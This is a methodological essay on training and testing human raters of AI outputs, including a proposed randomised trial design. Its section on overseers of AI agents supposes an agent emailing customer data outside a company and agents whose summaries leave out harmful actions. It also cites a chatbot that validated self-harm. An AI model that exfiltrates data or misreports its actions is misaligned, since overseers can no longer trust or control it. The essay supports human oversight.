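*Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from before and after training. The study examined whether AI replies to people in counselling encouraged them to reflect or took over their thinking and decisions. Seven graduate students in clinical psychology scored replies from five language models on attributes such as directive advice and open questions. They then attended a workshop about their disagreements and did a second round of scoring. The standard was the consensus of three clinical experts.

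| Rater | Agreement before | Agreement after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.2% | 82.8% | +1.6 |
| 2 | 76.6% | 80.2% | +3.6 |
| 3 | 72.7% | 78.7% | +6.0 |
| 4 | 75.6% | 76.4% | +0.8 |
| 5 | 70.8% | 78.6% | +7.8 |
| 6 | 68.3% | 76.1% | +7.8 |
| 7 | 69.9% | 69.0% | −0.9 |

Badawi and colleagues report an average gain of 4.6 points for six raters. They excluded the seventh, partly because that rater's agreement had fallen, which makes the workshop look more effective. The average gain for all seven is 3.8 points, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 7.0. The exclusion also raised the final average agreement from 77.4% to 78.8%.

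It is unclear whether the raters scored the same replies in both rounds. The main text describes a single calibration set of ten client messages, but according to an appendix, the two rounds used different sets. The number of scores supports the appendix. Each message came with five AI replies and required 80 scores, so scoring all ten messages would take 800 scores per rater. Each rater gave at most 400 per round, which fits two sets of five messages.

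If the raters did score the same replies twice, the gain does not show that they learned anything they could apply to new ones. A rater who starts at 74% disagrees with the experts on about 104 of 400 scores. If the workshop covers these disagreements and she remembers 18 of the corrected answers, her agreement rises by 4.5 points. That is almost exactly the average gain of the six remaining raters, and she could achieve it without learning any general rule that would help her score new replies.

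If the two sets were different, memory is a less likely explanation, but the second set may have been easier. With only five messages in each set, one unusually clear message could have raised everyone's score. The raters may also have become more familiar with the scoring form. Rater 3 gave 356 valid scores in the first round and 400 in the second. Without a group that skipped the workshop, we can't separate the workshop's effect from these other possible causes.

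The published figures don't show whether the raters became stricter, as many trainees in the health trials did. In the second round, five of the six remaining raters gave slightly lower scores than the experts on average. Badawi and colleagues interpret this as mild caution that is unlikely to exaggerate the risk. But on six of the ten attributes of AI replies, a lower score means a riskier reply, so an average over all the attributes doesn't show whether a rater was strict or lenient.

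The raters agreed with the experts least often on five yes-or-no warnings, such as whether a reply contained potentially harmful reassurance. These warnings are the closest thing in the study to safe-or-unsafe labels. After the workshop, agreement on them averaged 73%, compared with 87% on questions about the client's message.

### Untrained raters of self-driving plans

Worked examples appeared to help in a study of self-driving systems. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) showed raters an expert driver's path through a difficult traffic scene and the path an AI system had planned for the same scene. The raters judged whether the AI's path added a danger, answering yes, no or not sure.

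Three researchers from the project and two people from outside it labelled 151 scenes. The researchers agreed on 79% of scenes, with a kappa of 0.71, while the outsiders were less consistent. They found it hard to imagine, from a path drawn on camera images, how the vehicle would move, and so to anticipate what might go wrong.

Two of the three researchers were also inconsistent at first, but they improved considerably after the team added more examples to the instructions, including some of when to count a possible future danger and when to answer "not sure". Sun and colleagues conclude that people can learn to label such scenes consistently, and that the outsiders' results should not count against them because the team ran out of time to train them.

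That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Sun and colleagues give no figures for the researchers' agreement before and after the new examples. Nobody randomly assigned raters to training, and the researchers differed from the outsiders in more than the instructions they read. They worked on the project, so they may have learned its standard from colleagues or from seeing more scenes. The published comparison also leaves out scenes that raters marked "not sure", which were probably among the hardest.

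Leaving out difficult cases can greatly change a result. Sun and colleagues trained an AI classifier on human labels, and in a small test its accuracy rose from 72% to 100% when they removed the scenes on which the three researchers disagreed. The same could happen with human trainees if a project tested them only on cases that experts found easy.

The study also suggests showing raters an expert's choice as an alternative to teaching them the expert standard. Every scene showed the expert's path, so raters could compare the two paths without remembering how an expert would drive. This works for driving because recordings of human drivers already exist, but a rater who judges a chatbot's reply to a new question usually has no expert reply to compare it with.

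### How AI rating differs from the health trials

The randomised trials in health and social care remain the strongest evidence that novices can learn an expert standard. But the cases in those trials listed the relevant cues, and learning how heavily to weigh a cue doesn't help a rater who overlooks it. Someone rating an AI tutor has to notice for herself that the tutor, in a correct and friendly answer, has done the student's work.

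Feedback might help more if it marked the relevant passage, just as the mammography course showed radiologists the important findings on each image. Badawi and colleagues had their raters highlight the words that justified each score. A trainer could compare these highlights with an expert's to find out whether a rater missed a problem or saw it and judged it differently.

AI outputs also change more quickly than the cases in a health trial. A stroke will affect drivers in much the same way next year, but next year's AI model may fail in ways the training examples didn't include. Current models also differ a great deal. Badawi and colleagues scored replies on how far they failed to invite reflection with open questions, where 1 is the worst score. In single replies, Claude scored 0.18 and Gemini 0.91. A rater who had practised only on Claude's replies would have seen few examples of this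 fault.

The length of the exchange also matters. In the tutoring project, three AI judges decided by majority vote whether each reply or conversation was harmful. In tests designed to provoke unhealthy dependence on the tutor, they found harm in 17.7% of single replies and 77.8% of conversations. In tests for false or misleading information, the rates were 60.5% and 11.9%. A rater trained on single replies would therefore have practised mostly on a kind of failure that is less common in conversations.

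Some failures are hard to see because the reply sounds kind. Aquilina and colleagues describe a chatbot that recognised the danger when a user mentioned self-harm without any delusion, but treated self-harm as meaningful when the user had a delusion that it served a spiritual purpose. A rater who has learned that good replies acknowledge people's feelings might approve of the second reply. She would need contrasting examples in which the chatbot acknowledges the user's distress without accepting the false belief.

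Companies can also change the rules that raters apply. In the phone-agent study, switching from the strict protocol to the minimal one raised the share of actions labelled unsafe from 7.5% to 34%, so at least 26.5% of the labels differed. A rater who had learned the strict protocol perfectly would match at most 73.5% of the minimal protocol's labels and fail an 80% pass mark. She would need retraining after such a change, but someone would first have to relabel the old expert-judged cases, which would otherwise mislead her.

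Finally, many raters do not stay long enough to justify a long course, whereas a doctor who improves after eight hours of training may use the skill for decades. The tutoring project describes a workload of 100 single questions and 50 conversations for each crowd worker, which takes about nine hours at the undergraduates' average speed. An eight-hour course like the one for reviewers of medical trials would nearly double the paid time. Longer preparation was easier to justify in the counselling project, which spent 15 hours on training and workshops for its raters and then used them for 163 hours of labelling.

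Pay also affects how much preparation a project can expect from its raters. Hazra and colleagues paid undergraduates US$5 an hour, crowd workers US$10 and doctoral students US$15, and also paid the doctoral students for time spent in calibration. Even the crowd workers had degrees and an approval rate of at least 98% on the recruitment platform. The results may not apply to raters chosen less strictly, or to people who label distressing material all day.

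### Overseers of AI agents

None of the 2026 projects described above trained people to oversee AI agents, which means judging an agent's actions while it is still working.

Ordinary actions can be harmful in combination. An agent might open a list of customers, copy their details into a summary and email the summary to an address outside the company. Each step could be part of a legitimate task. An overseer who has practised only on single actions may approve all three, so she needs practice on whole records of an agent's actions that show where an expert would have intervened.

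Longer material is somewhat harder for raters. In the tutoring project, kappa was about 0.05 lower for conversations than for single questions. Hazra and colleagues suggest that raters were unsure when the risk emerged. The conversations had only five to eight turns, and the undergraduates spent about six minutes on each. At that pace, reading a record of 200 actions would take between two and a half and four hours. An overseer who has to keep up with the agent must skip most of the record, so she needs to be trained to choose which parts to read.

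The emergency doctors who played Night Shift also had to decide quickly, and making their simulated shift more demanding did not remove the benefit of the game. This is encouraging, but each patient required one main decision, and the doctors knew they had to make it. An overseer also has to recognise when a decision is needed.

Harmful actions are likely to be rare, which tends to make people miss them. Harmless actions are also so numerous that even a low rate of false alarms can interrupt users too often. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions per task, and its users will tolerate one mistaken interruption in every five tasks. The overseer can then flag only about one harmless action in 1,000. The table shows how many harmful actions she would catch at different levels of discrimination.

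| Discrimination (d′) | Harmful actions caught |
|---|---|
| 1.68 | 8% |
| 3 | 46% |
| 4 | 82% |

The first row uses the d′ of the hypothetical rater in the earlier examples. If she kept her usual threshold, which flags 20% of safe cases, she would interrupt the agent about 40 times per task. The lessons on elder abuse and fitness to drive mainly changed people's thresholds. If training had a similar effect on overseers, they would either interrupt the agent too often or miss most harmful actions. They need better discrimination, or a way to check a suspicious action without stopping the work.

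Overseers may also depend on the agent's account of what it did. In the driving trial, researchers chose the cues and stated them accurately, but an agent that reports "I removed the duplicate files" may have deleted something else as well. Suppose its summaries leave out the harmful action in 40% of harmful cases, and an overseer recognises 90% of the harmful actions they mention. If she reads only the summaries, she catches 54% of harmful cases. Even perfect judgement of the summaries would raise this only to 60%. Learning when to open the full record could help her much more.

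The moderation project *RuleSafe-VL* also had to decide which cases people should check. It had two AI models label each case twice and sent the case to experts if any of the four labels differed. The models could still have shared a mistake when all four labels matched, so the experts also checked a random sample of 300 such cases. An overseer could similarly open the full record for a random sample of tasks that the agent reports as routine. Her training should then include some cases where the agent's summary is reassuring but the full record gives cause for concern.

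## How should a trial of such training be designed?

A company that hires raters to label chatbot replies as safe or unsafe under a written policy may want to know whether practice on expert-judged cases would bring the raters' judgements of borderline replies closer to those of its specialists. A randomised trial could answer this, and the health trials show which mistakes to avoid.

### Four versions of the training

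The trial randomly divides raters into four groups, or arms. Every rater reads the same policy, learns what share of the pool of practice replies the experts called unsafe, and judges 40 replies drawn at random from that pool.

| Arm | What raters get in addition |
|---|---|
| Practice only | Nothing |
| Labels | The experts' label after each reply |
| Labels and reasons | The label and a short explanation of it |
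| Policy summary | A lesson before the practice on how the experts weigh the cues, but no labels |

Comparing "labels" with "practice only" measures the effect of the expert labels. Comparing "labels and reasons" with "labels" measures the effect of the explanations, and comparing "policy summary" with "practice only" measures the effect of the lesson. The company could choose between "policy summary" and "labels and reasons" by comparing them directly, but this wouldn't show why one worked better, because they differ in several ways.

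Raters who see labels also find out how common unsafe replies are, which could change their threshold even if they learned nothing else. Telling all raters the share of unsafe replies removes most of that difference. Reading also takes time, so the software should keep raters in every arm on each reply for the same minimum time and record how long they spend on the session.

An untreated control group can't separate the effect of learning from that of extra time or attention. In the driving trial, the control students received only a message of encouragement. Mohan and colleagues compared Night Shift with doctors' usual education because the profession already used its best courses, including a two-day one that over 80% of doctors at non-trauma centres take every four years. That comparison suits a hospital deciding whether to add the game, but it doesn't show why doctors improved. Suppose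 untreated raters agreed with experts on 70% of replies, practice-only raters on 74% and raters who saw labels on 78%. With only an untreated control, the company would attribute all eight percentage points of improvement to the labels, although it could have gained four of them from practice alone, without paying any experts.

Raters who know each other may also share the experts' answers. Players had to log in to Night Shift with an email address, so the researchers could check whether any doctors in the control group had played it.

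### Choosing the borderline cases in advance

The researchers should decide which replies are borderline before any trainee sees them, so that they cannot choose a definition that favours the training. One method is to have five experts judge a large pool of replies and to keep those on which they split three to two. This rule will miss some borderline replies and select some clear ones. It has a 58% chance of selecting a reply on which experts in general would divide 60 to 40, and an 8% chance of selecting one on which they would divide 90 to 10.

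A second panel of five then judges the selected replies, and its answers become the expert standard. Using the first panel's answers would understate how often experts agree. That panel split three to two on every selected reply, so only four of its ten possible pairs of experts agree on each one, a rate of 40%. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which tests whether a language model can replace human annotators, recommends at least three annotators because two give no consensus to compare with.

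Expert time would be a large part of the cost. If one reply in five splits the first panel, finding 160 borderline replies takes 4,000 judgements on 800 candidates, and the second panel adds 800 judgements. At a minute each, that is 80 hours. The outcome measure determines whether those hours are better spent on more replies or on more experts per reply. In simulated comparisons of two AI models, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that extra ratings per item helped more when the metric was mean absolute error, while extra items helped more when the metric counted wins.

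### How well experts predict one another

Researchers usually score raters against the panel's majority, which treats a three-to-two vote like a unanimous one. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) recommends scoring against one expert at a time and averaging the scores. The paper is about automatic classifiers, but the method works equally well for trainees.

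Their argument does not cover tasks where every case has a right answer and a mistake does the same harm whether the case was obvious or hard. They prove that if nobody knows the right answers in such a task, no fixed panel size guarantees the true score. They think such tasks are uncommon. Some safety labelling comes close, though, because dangerous advice can hurt a user just as badly when experts find it hard to spot.

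Resnick and colleagues also show that a score against imperfect labels can mislead. If the experts are wrong on 10% of replies, a rater who is always right matches them on 90%, and so does a rater who copies all their mistakes and adds as many of her own, though she is right on only 80%. Training on expert labels could produce the second kind of rater. The company should therefore include some replies it can check independently, for example by looking up whether a recommended drug dose exceeds the safe maximum.

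The trial also needs a benchmark for a good score. The table shows how often different judges would agree with one additional expert, assuming the experts answer independently.

| How experts divide on a reply | One expert | Majority of three experts | A judge who always gives the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 10 | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| 80 to 20 | 68% | 74% | 80% |
| 60 to 40 | 52% | 53% | 60% |

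On replies that divide experts 60 to 40, a trainee who improves from 52% to 56% has moved halfway from a single expert's score (52%) to the highest possible score (60%). Without that comparison, her four-point gain would look trivial and her final score poor. Resnick and colleagues express such results as "rater equivalence", the number of people whose combined judgement does as well as the classifier. A trainee who agrees with individual experts on 72% of the 80-to-20 replies would have a rater equivalence between one and three experts.

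*AltRA-Test* (2026) repeatedly replaces one annotator's answers with a language model's and checks whether agreement within the panel holds up. Researchers could substitute a trainee in the same way, but the result would mean little on the most divided replies, where experts agree with each other only 52% of the time and a coin toss would agree with them 50% of the time.

### Five kinds of test case

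Immediately after training, each rater judges 100 replies without feedback.

| Replies | Number | What an advantage over "practice only" would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 10 | Raters remember particular answers |
| New, with familiar kinds of harm | 40 | They have learned something general |
| New, with a kind of harm absent from training | 20 | The learning extends to other topics |
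| New, from a newer AI model | 20 | It survives a change in how replies are written |
| New and clear-cut | 10 | They have not become too strict or lenient on easy replies |

All but the last ten are borderline. The 40 new replies with familiar kinds of harm provide the main result.

Researchers should randomly choose which replies each rater sees in training, so that the replies some raters practise on are new to others. Seen and new replies are then equally difficult on average. The newer model's replies should answer the same sort of prompts as the older model's. Otherwise, the researchers couldn't tell whether the model or the topic caused a difference in how well raters matched the experts.

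The researchers should compare the arms separately for each kind of reply. Everyone may score lower on the newer model's replies simply because they are harder. If the gap between trained and practice-only raters also shrinks, the training probably carries over less well. The researchers must also base the policy summary on replies that do not appear in any rater's test. The elder-abuse and driving teams' summaries drew on the experts' answers to the test cases.

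### What to measure, and when

Raters answer "safe" or "unsafe" and also rate the danger from 0 to 100. The main outcome is discrimination. The researchers report the threshold separately, as Mohan and colleagues did in the 36-case simulation, because a threshold shift may be useful but is easier to produce by other means. The researchers also report the average absolute difference between the raters' danger ratings and the experts'.

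Training can make raters better at telling safe replies from unsafe ones and still lead to worse decisions overall. If it raises the hit rate from 70% to 85% and the false-alarm rate from 10% to 15%, d′ rises from 1.81 to 2.07. Among 1,000 routine replies of which ten are unsafe, the trained rater misses 1.5 instead of 3 on average, but makes about 149 false alarms instead of 99. The training is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 33 times as bad as a false alarm. The company should decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm before it sees the results, and show how the conclusion changes with other ratios.

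The raters take a second test on new replies after six weeks. Each rater gets the two sets of replies in random order, so a harder second set can't be mistaken for forgetting.

Finally, the raters label 1,000 replies as ordinary paid work, without feedback. Ten unsafe replies are scattered among them. At 30 seconds per reply, this takes a little over eight hours. This stage has to come after the six-week test, because a long run of safe replies could change raters' thresholds and distort that test. Ten unsafe replies are too few to judge any one rater, so the results can only be used to compare the arms. Mohan and colleagues had the same problem in hospitals, where severe injuries were too rare to estimate doctors' discrimination and thresholds precisely, so they used a simulation to estimate them.

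### Why many raters can't make up for few cases

With five unsafe test cases, as in the elder-abuse trial, a rater's hit rate can only change in steps of 20 percentage points. If she would catch 85% of unsafe cases in the long run, the standard error of her score is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 5) = 0.16, or 16 points. The main test here has about 20 unsafe replies, which halves the standard error to 8 points.

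Averaging over many raters reduces this noise, but not the error that comes from testing only a sample of cases. If the lesson happens to suit three of the five unsafe cases especially well, adding a thousand raters won't correct for that. The trial would measure the lesson's effect on those five cases very precisely but provide little evidence of its effect on other unsafe cases.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, give a formula that allows for both samples. It applies when each person belongs to one arm, the arms are equal in size and every case appears in both:

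SE = 2 × √[R/p + T/q + E/(p × q)]

SE is the standard error of the difference between two arms, p is the total number of raters in both arms, and q is the number of cases. R is the variance between raters, and E is the remaining variance of single judgements. T is a quarter of the variance between cases in the benefit of training. Adding raters shrinks the first and third terms but not T/q, so the standard error cannot fall below 2√(T/q).

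Using the same cases in every arm helps because differences in the cases' overall difficulty then cancel when the arms are compared, instead of adding to the error.

### How many raters?

The usual calculation ignores the variation between cases. To have an 80% chance (the power) of detecting a moderate effect of d = 0.5 with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each arm needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.5² ≈ 63

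raters, or 64 with a correction for estimating the standard deviation. If 42% drop out, as in the driving trial's intervention group, the company must recruit 64 / 0.58, or about 110 per arm.

An invented example shows what the calculation leaves out. Training brings raters five points closer to the experts on the 100-point scale, with R = 90 and E = 400. Over 40 cases, raters' averages have a standard deviation of √(90 + 400/40) = 10, so d is 0.5. The benefit of training has a standard deviation of 10 points across cases, so T = 25. The power figures in the table are approximate and somewhat too high for ten cases.

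| Test cases | 64 raters per arm | 1,000 raters per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 35% |
| 40 | 56% | 86% |
| 100 | 71% | Over 99% |

A trial with ten cases would probably miss a real effect, even with a thousand raters per arm. Such small samples of cases are common. Judd and colleagues mention a review of research on judging deception in which the average study had 80 participants judging only 12 people.

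Few raters will judge hundreds of borderline replies carefully, so Judd and colleagues suggest giving different groups of raters different cases. The company could prepare four sets of 40 replies and give each set to a quarter of the raters in every arm. The trial would then cover 160 replies without giving any rater more work. In the example, this design would have 80% power if about 78 raters per arm finished. With 42% dropout, the company would need to recruit about 135 per arm, or 540 in all.

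Power depends on how many raters and how many cases a trial has, so a target for the total number of judgements is not enough. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, such as 40 people with 40 stimuli. In the example trial, 1,600 judgements per arm would give 45% power with 40 raters and 40 cases, but only 31% with 160 raters and ten cases.

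These numbers are for one main comparison, "labels and reasons" against "practice only". The explanations alone probably add less. If their effect is d = 0.25, detecting it takes about 250 finishers per arm, before allowing for variation between cases. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which covers comparisons of generative models, warns against reading inconclusive results as evidence of equality and calls for a pilot or a power analysis. A pilot would also give the company its own rough values for R, T and E.

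### Analysing raters and cases together

A single regression can estimate discrimination and threshold while treating both raters and cases as samples:

z(chance of flagging) = −c + d′ × u + rater effects + case effects

Here u is +½ if the expert called the reply unsafe and −½ if safe. The researchers let both c and d′ differ between arms. The rater effects let threshold and discrimination vary between raters, and the case effects let the flag rate and the effect of training vary between replies. To follow Resnick and colleagues' advice, the researchers can fit the model once for each expert and average the results.

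A common shortcut is to analyse raters' averages and cases' averages separately. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, a paper on brain imaging, calls this better than ignoring the cases but points out that it still does not keep false positives at the intended rate.

### When raters drop out

Recruiting 110 people instead of 64 makes up for the lost precision, but not for the bias that arises if different kinds of people leave each arm. Suppose half the raters in each arm would agree with the experts on 85% of replies and the other half on 65%, whatever training they receive. If constant corrections drive away 40% of the weaker raters in the "labels" arm and nobody else leaves, the average there rises from 75% to 77.5%, and the training appears to work although nobody has learned anything.

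Randomising raters after the baseline cases can prevent some of this loss. In the driving trial, Harries and colleagues assigned the occupational therapy students to groups when they registered, before the first of 47 pre-training cases. A student who gave up on the twentieth case therefore left a gap in the results, even though the groups had not yet been treated differently. In the model trial, raters first judge 20 baseline replies, and only those who finish are randomised. Their baseline scores also make the comparison between groups more precise and help show whether raters who leave later differ from those who stay.

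Raters in every arm should receive the same pay for taking the tests. In the trial of the Night Shift simulation, where the rewards differed, far more players than controls took the test. The company should also invite raters who abandoned the training to take the tests, and analyse everyone in the arm they were randomly assigned to. Mohan and colleagues did so with the doctors who used the simulation, whether or not they had played it as instructed. Analysing only those who finished the training would again favour whichever arm lost its weaker raters.

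For scores that are still missing, the Night Shift protocol plans to fill gaps in patients' data statistically, and to test how the results change if the gaps are not random. A simple check of this kind asks how badly the missing raters would have to do to cancel the result. If trained finishers lead by five points and 10% of their arm is missing, the absent raters would have to score 45 points below the control average. With 42% missing, a shortfall of only seven points would be enough. (Both figures assume that the control group's missing raters resemble those who stayed.)

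### Blinding and preregistration

Raters know what training they receive, but they needn't know which version the researchers expect to work. The experts should finish their judgements before the trial starts, and the statistician should see only coded names for the arms. In the driving trial by Harries and colleagues, the analyst also did not know who had received the lesson.

They did not register that trial, on the grounds that it had no effect on patients' care. A trial of training is still worth registering, because there are many ways to score raters and the choice of outcome can decide whether the training appears to work. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers should publish the main outcome and comparison, the rule for borderline replies, the cost ratio and the grounds for excluding a rater. Publishing the grounds for exclusion would have mattered in the counselling project, which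 left out the one rater whose agreement fell after the workshop.

The Night Shift protocol specified a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit, because the team would stop promoting the game whether it did harm or had no effect. In a trial of rater training, a one-sided test would cut the 64 raters per arm to about 50. It is less suitable there, though, because AI projects already use such training and would need to know if it makes raters worse.

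If the trial finds a benefit, another team should try to repeat it with new replies as well as new raters. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends using a new, comparable and often larger sample of stimuli (here, the replies), because a second trial with the same replies could reproduce a result that depended on those particular replies.
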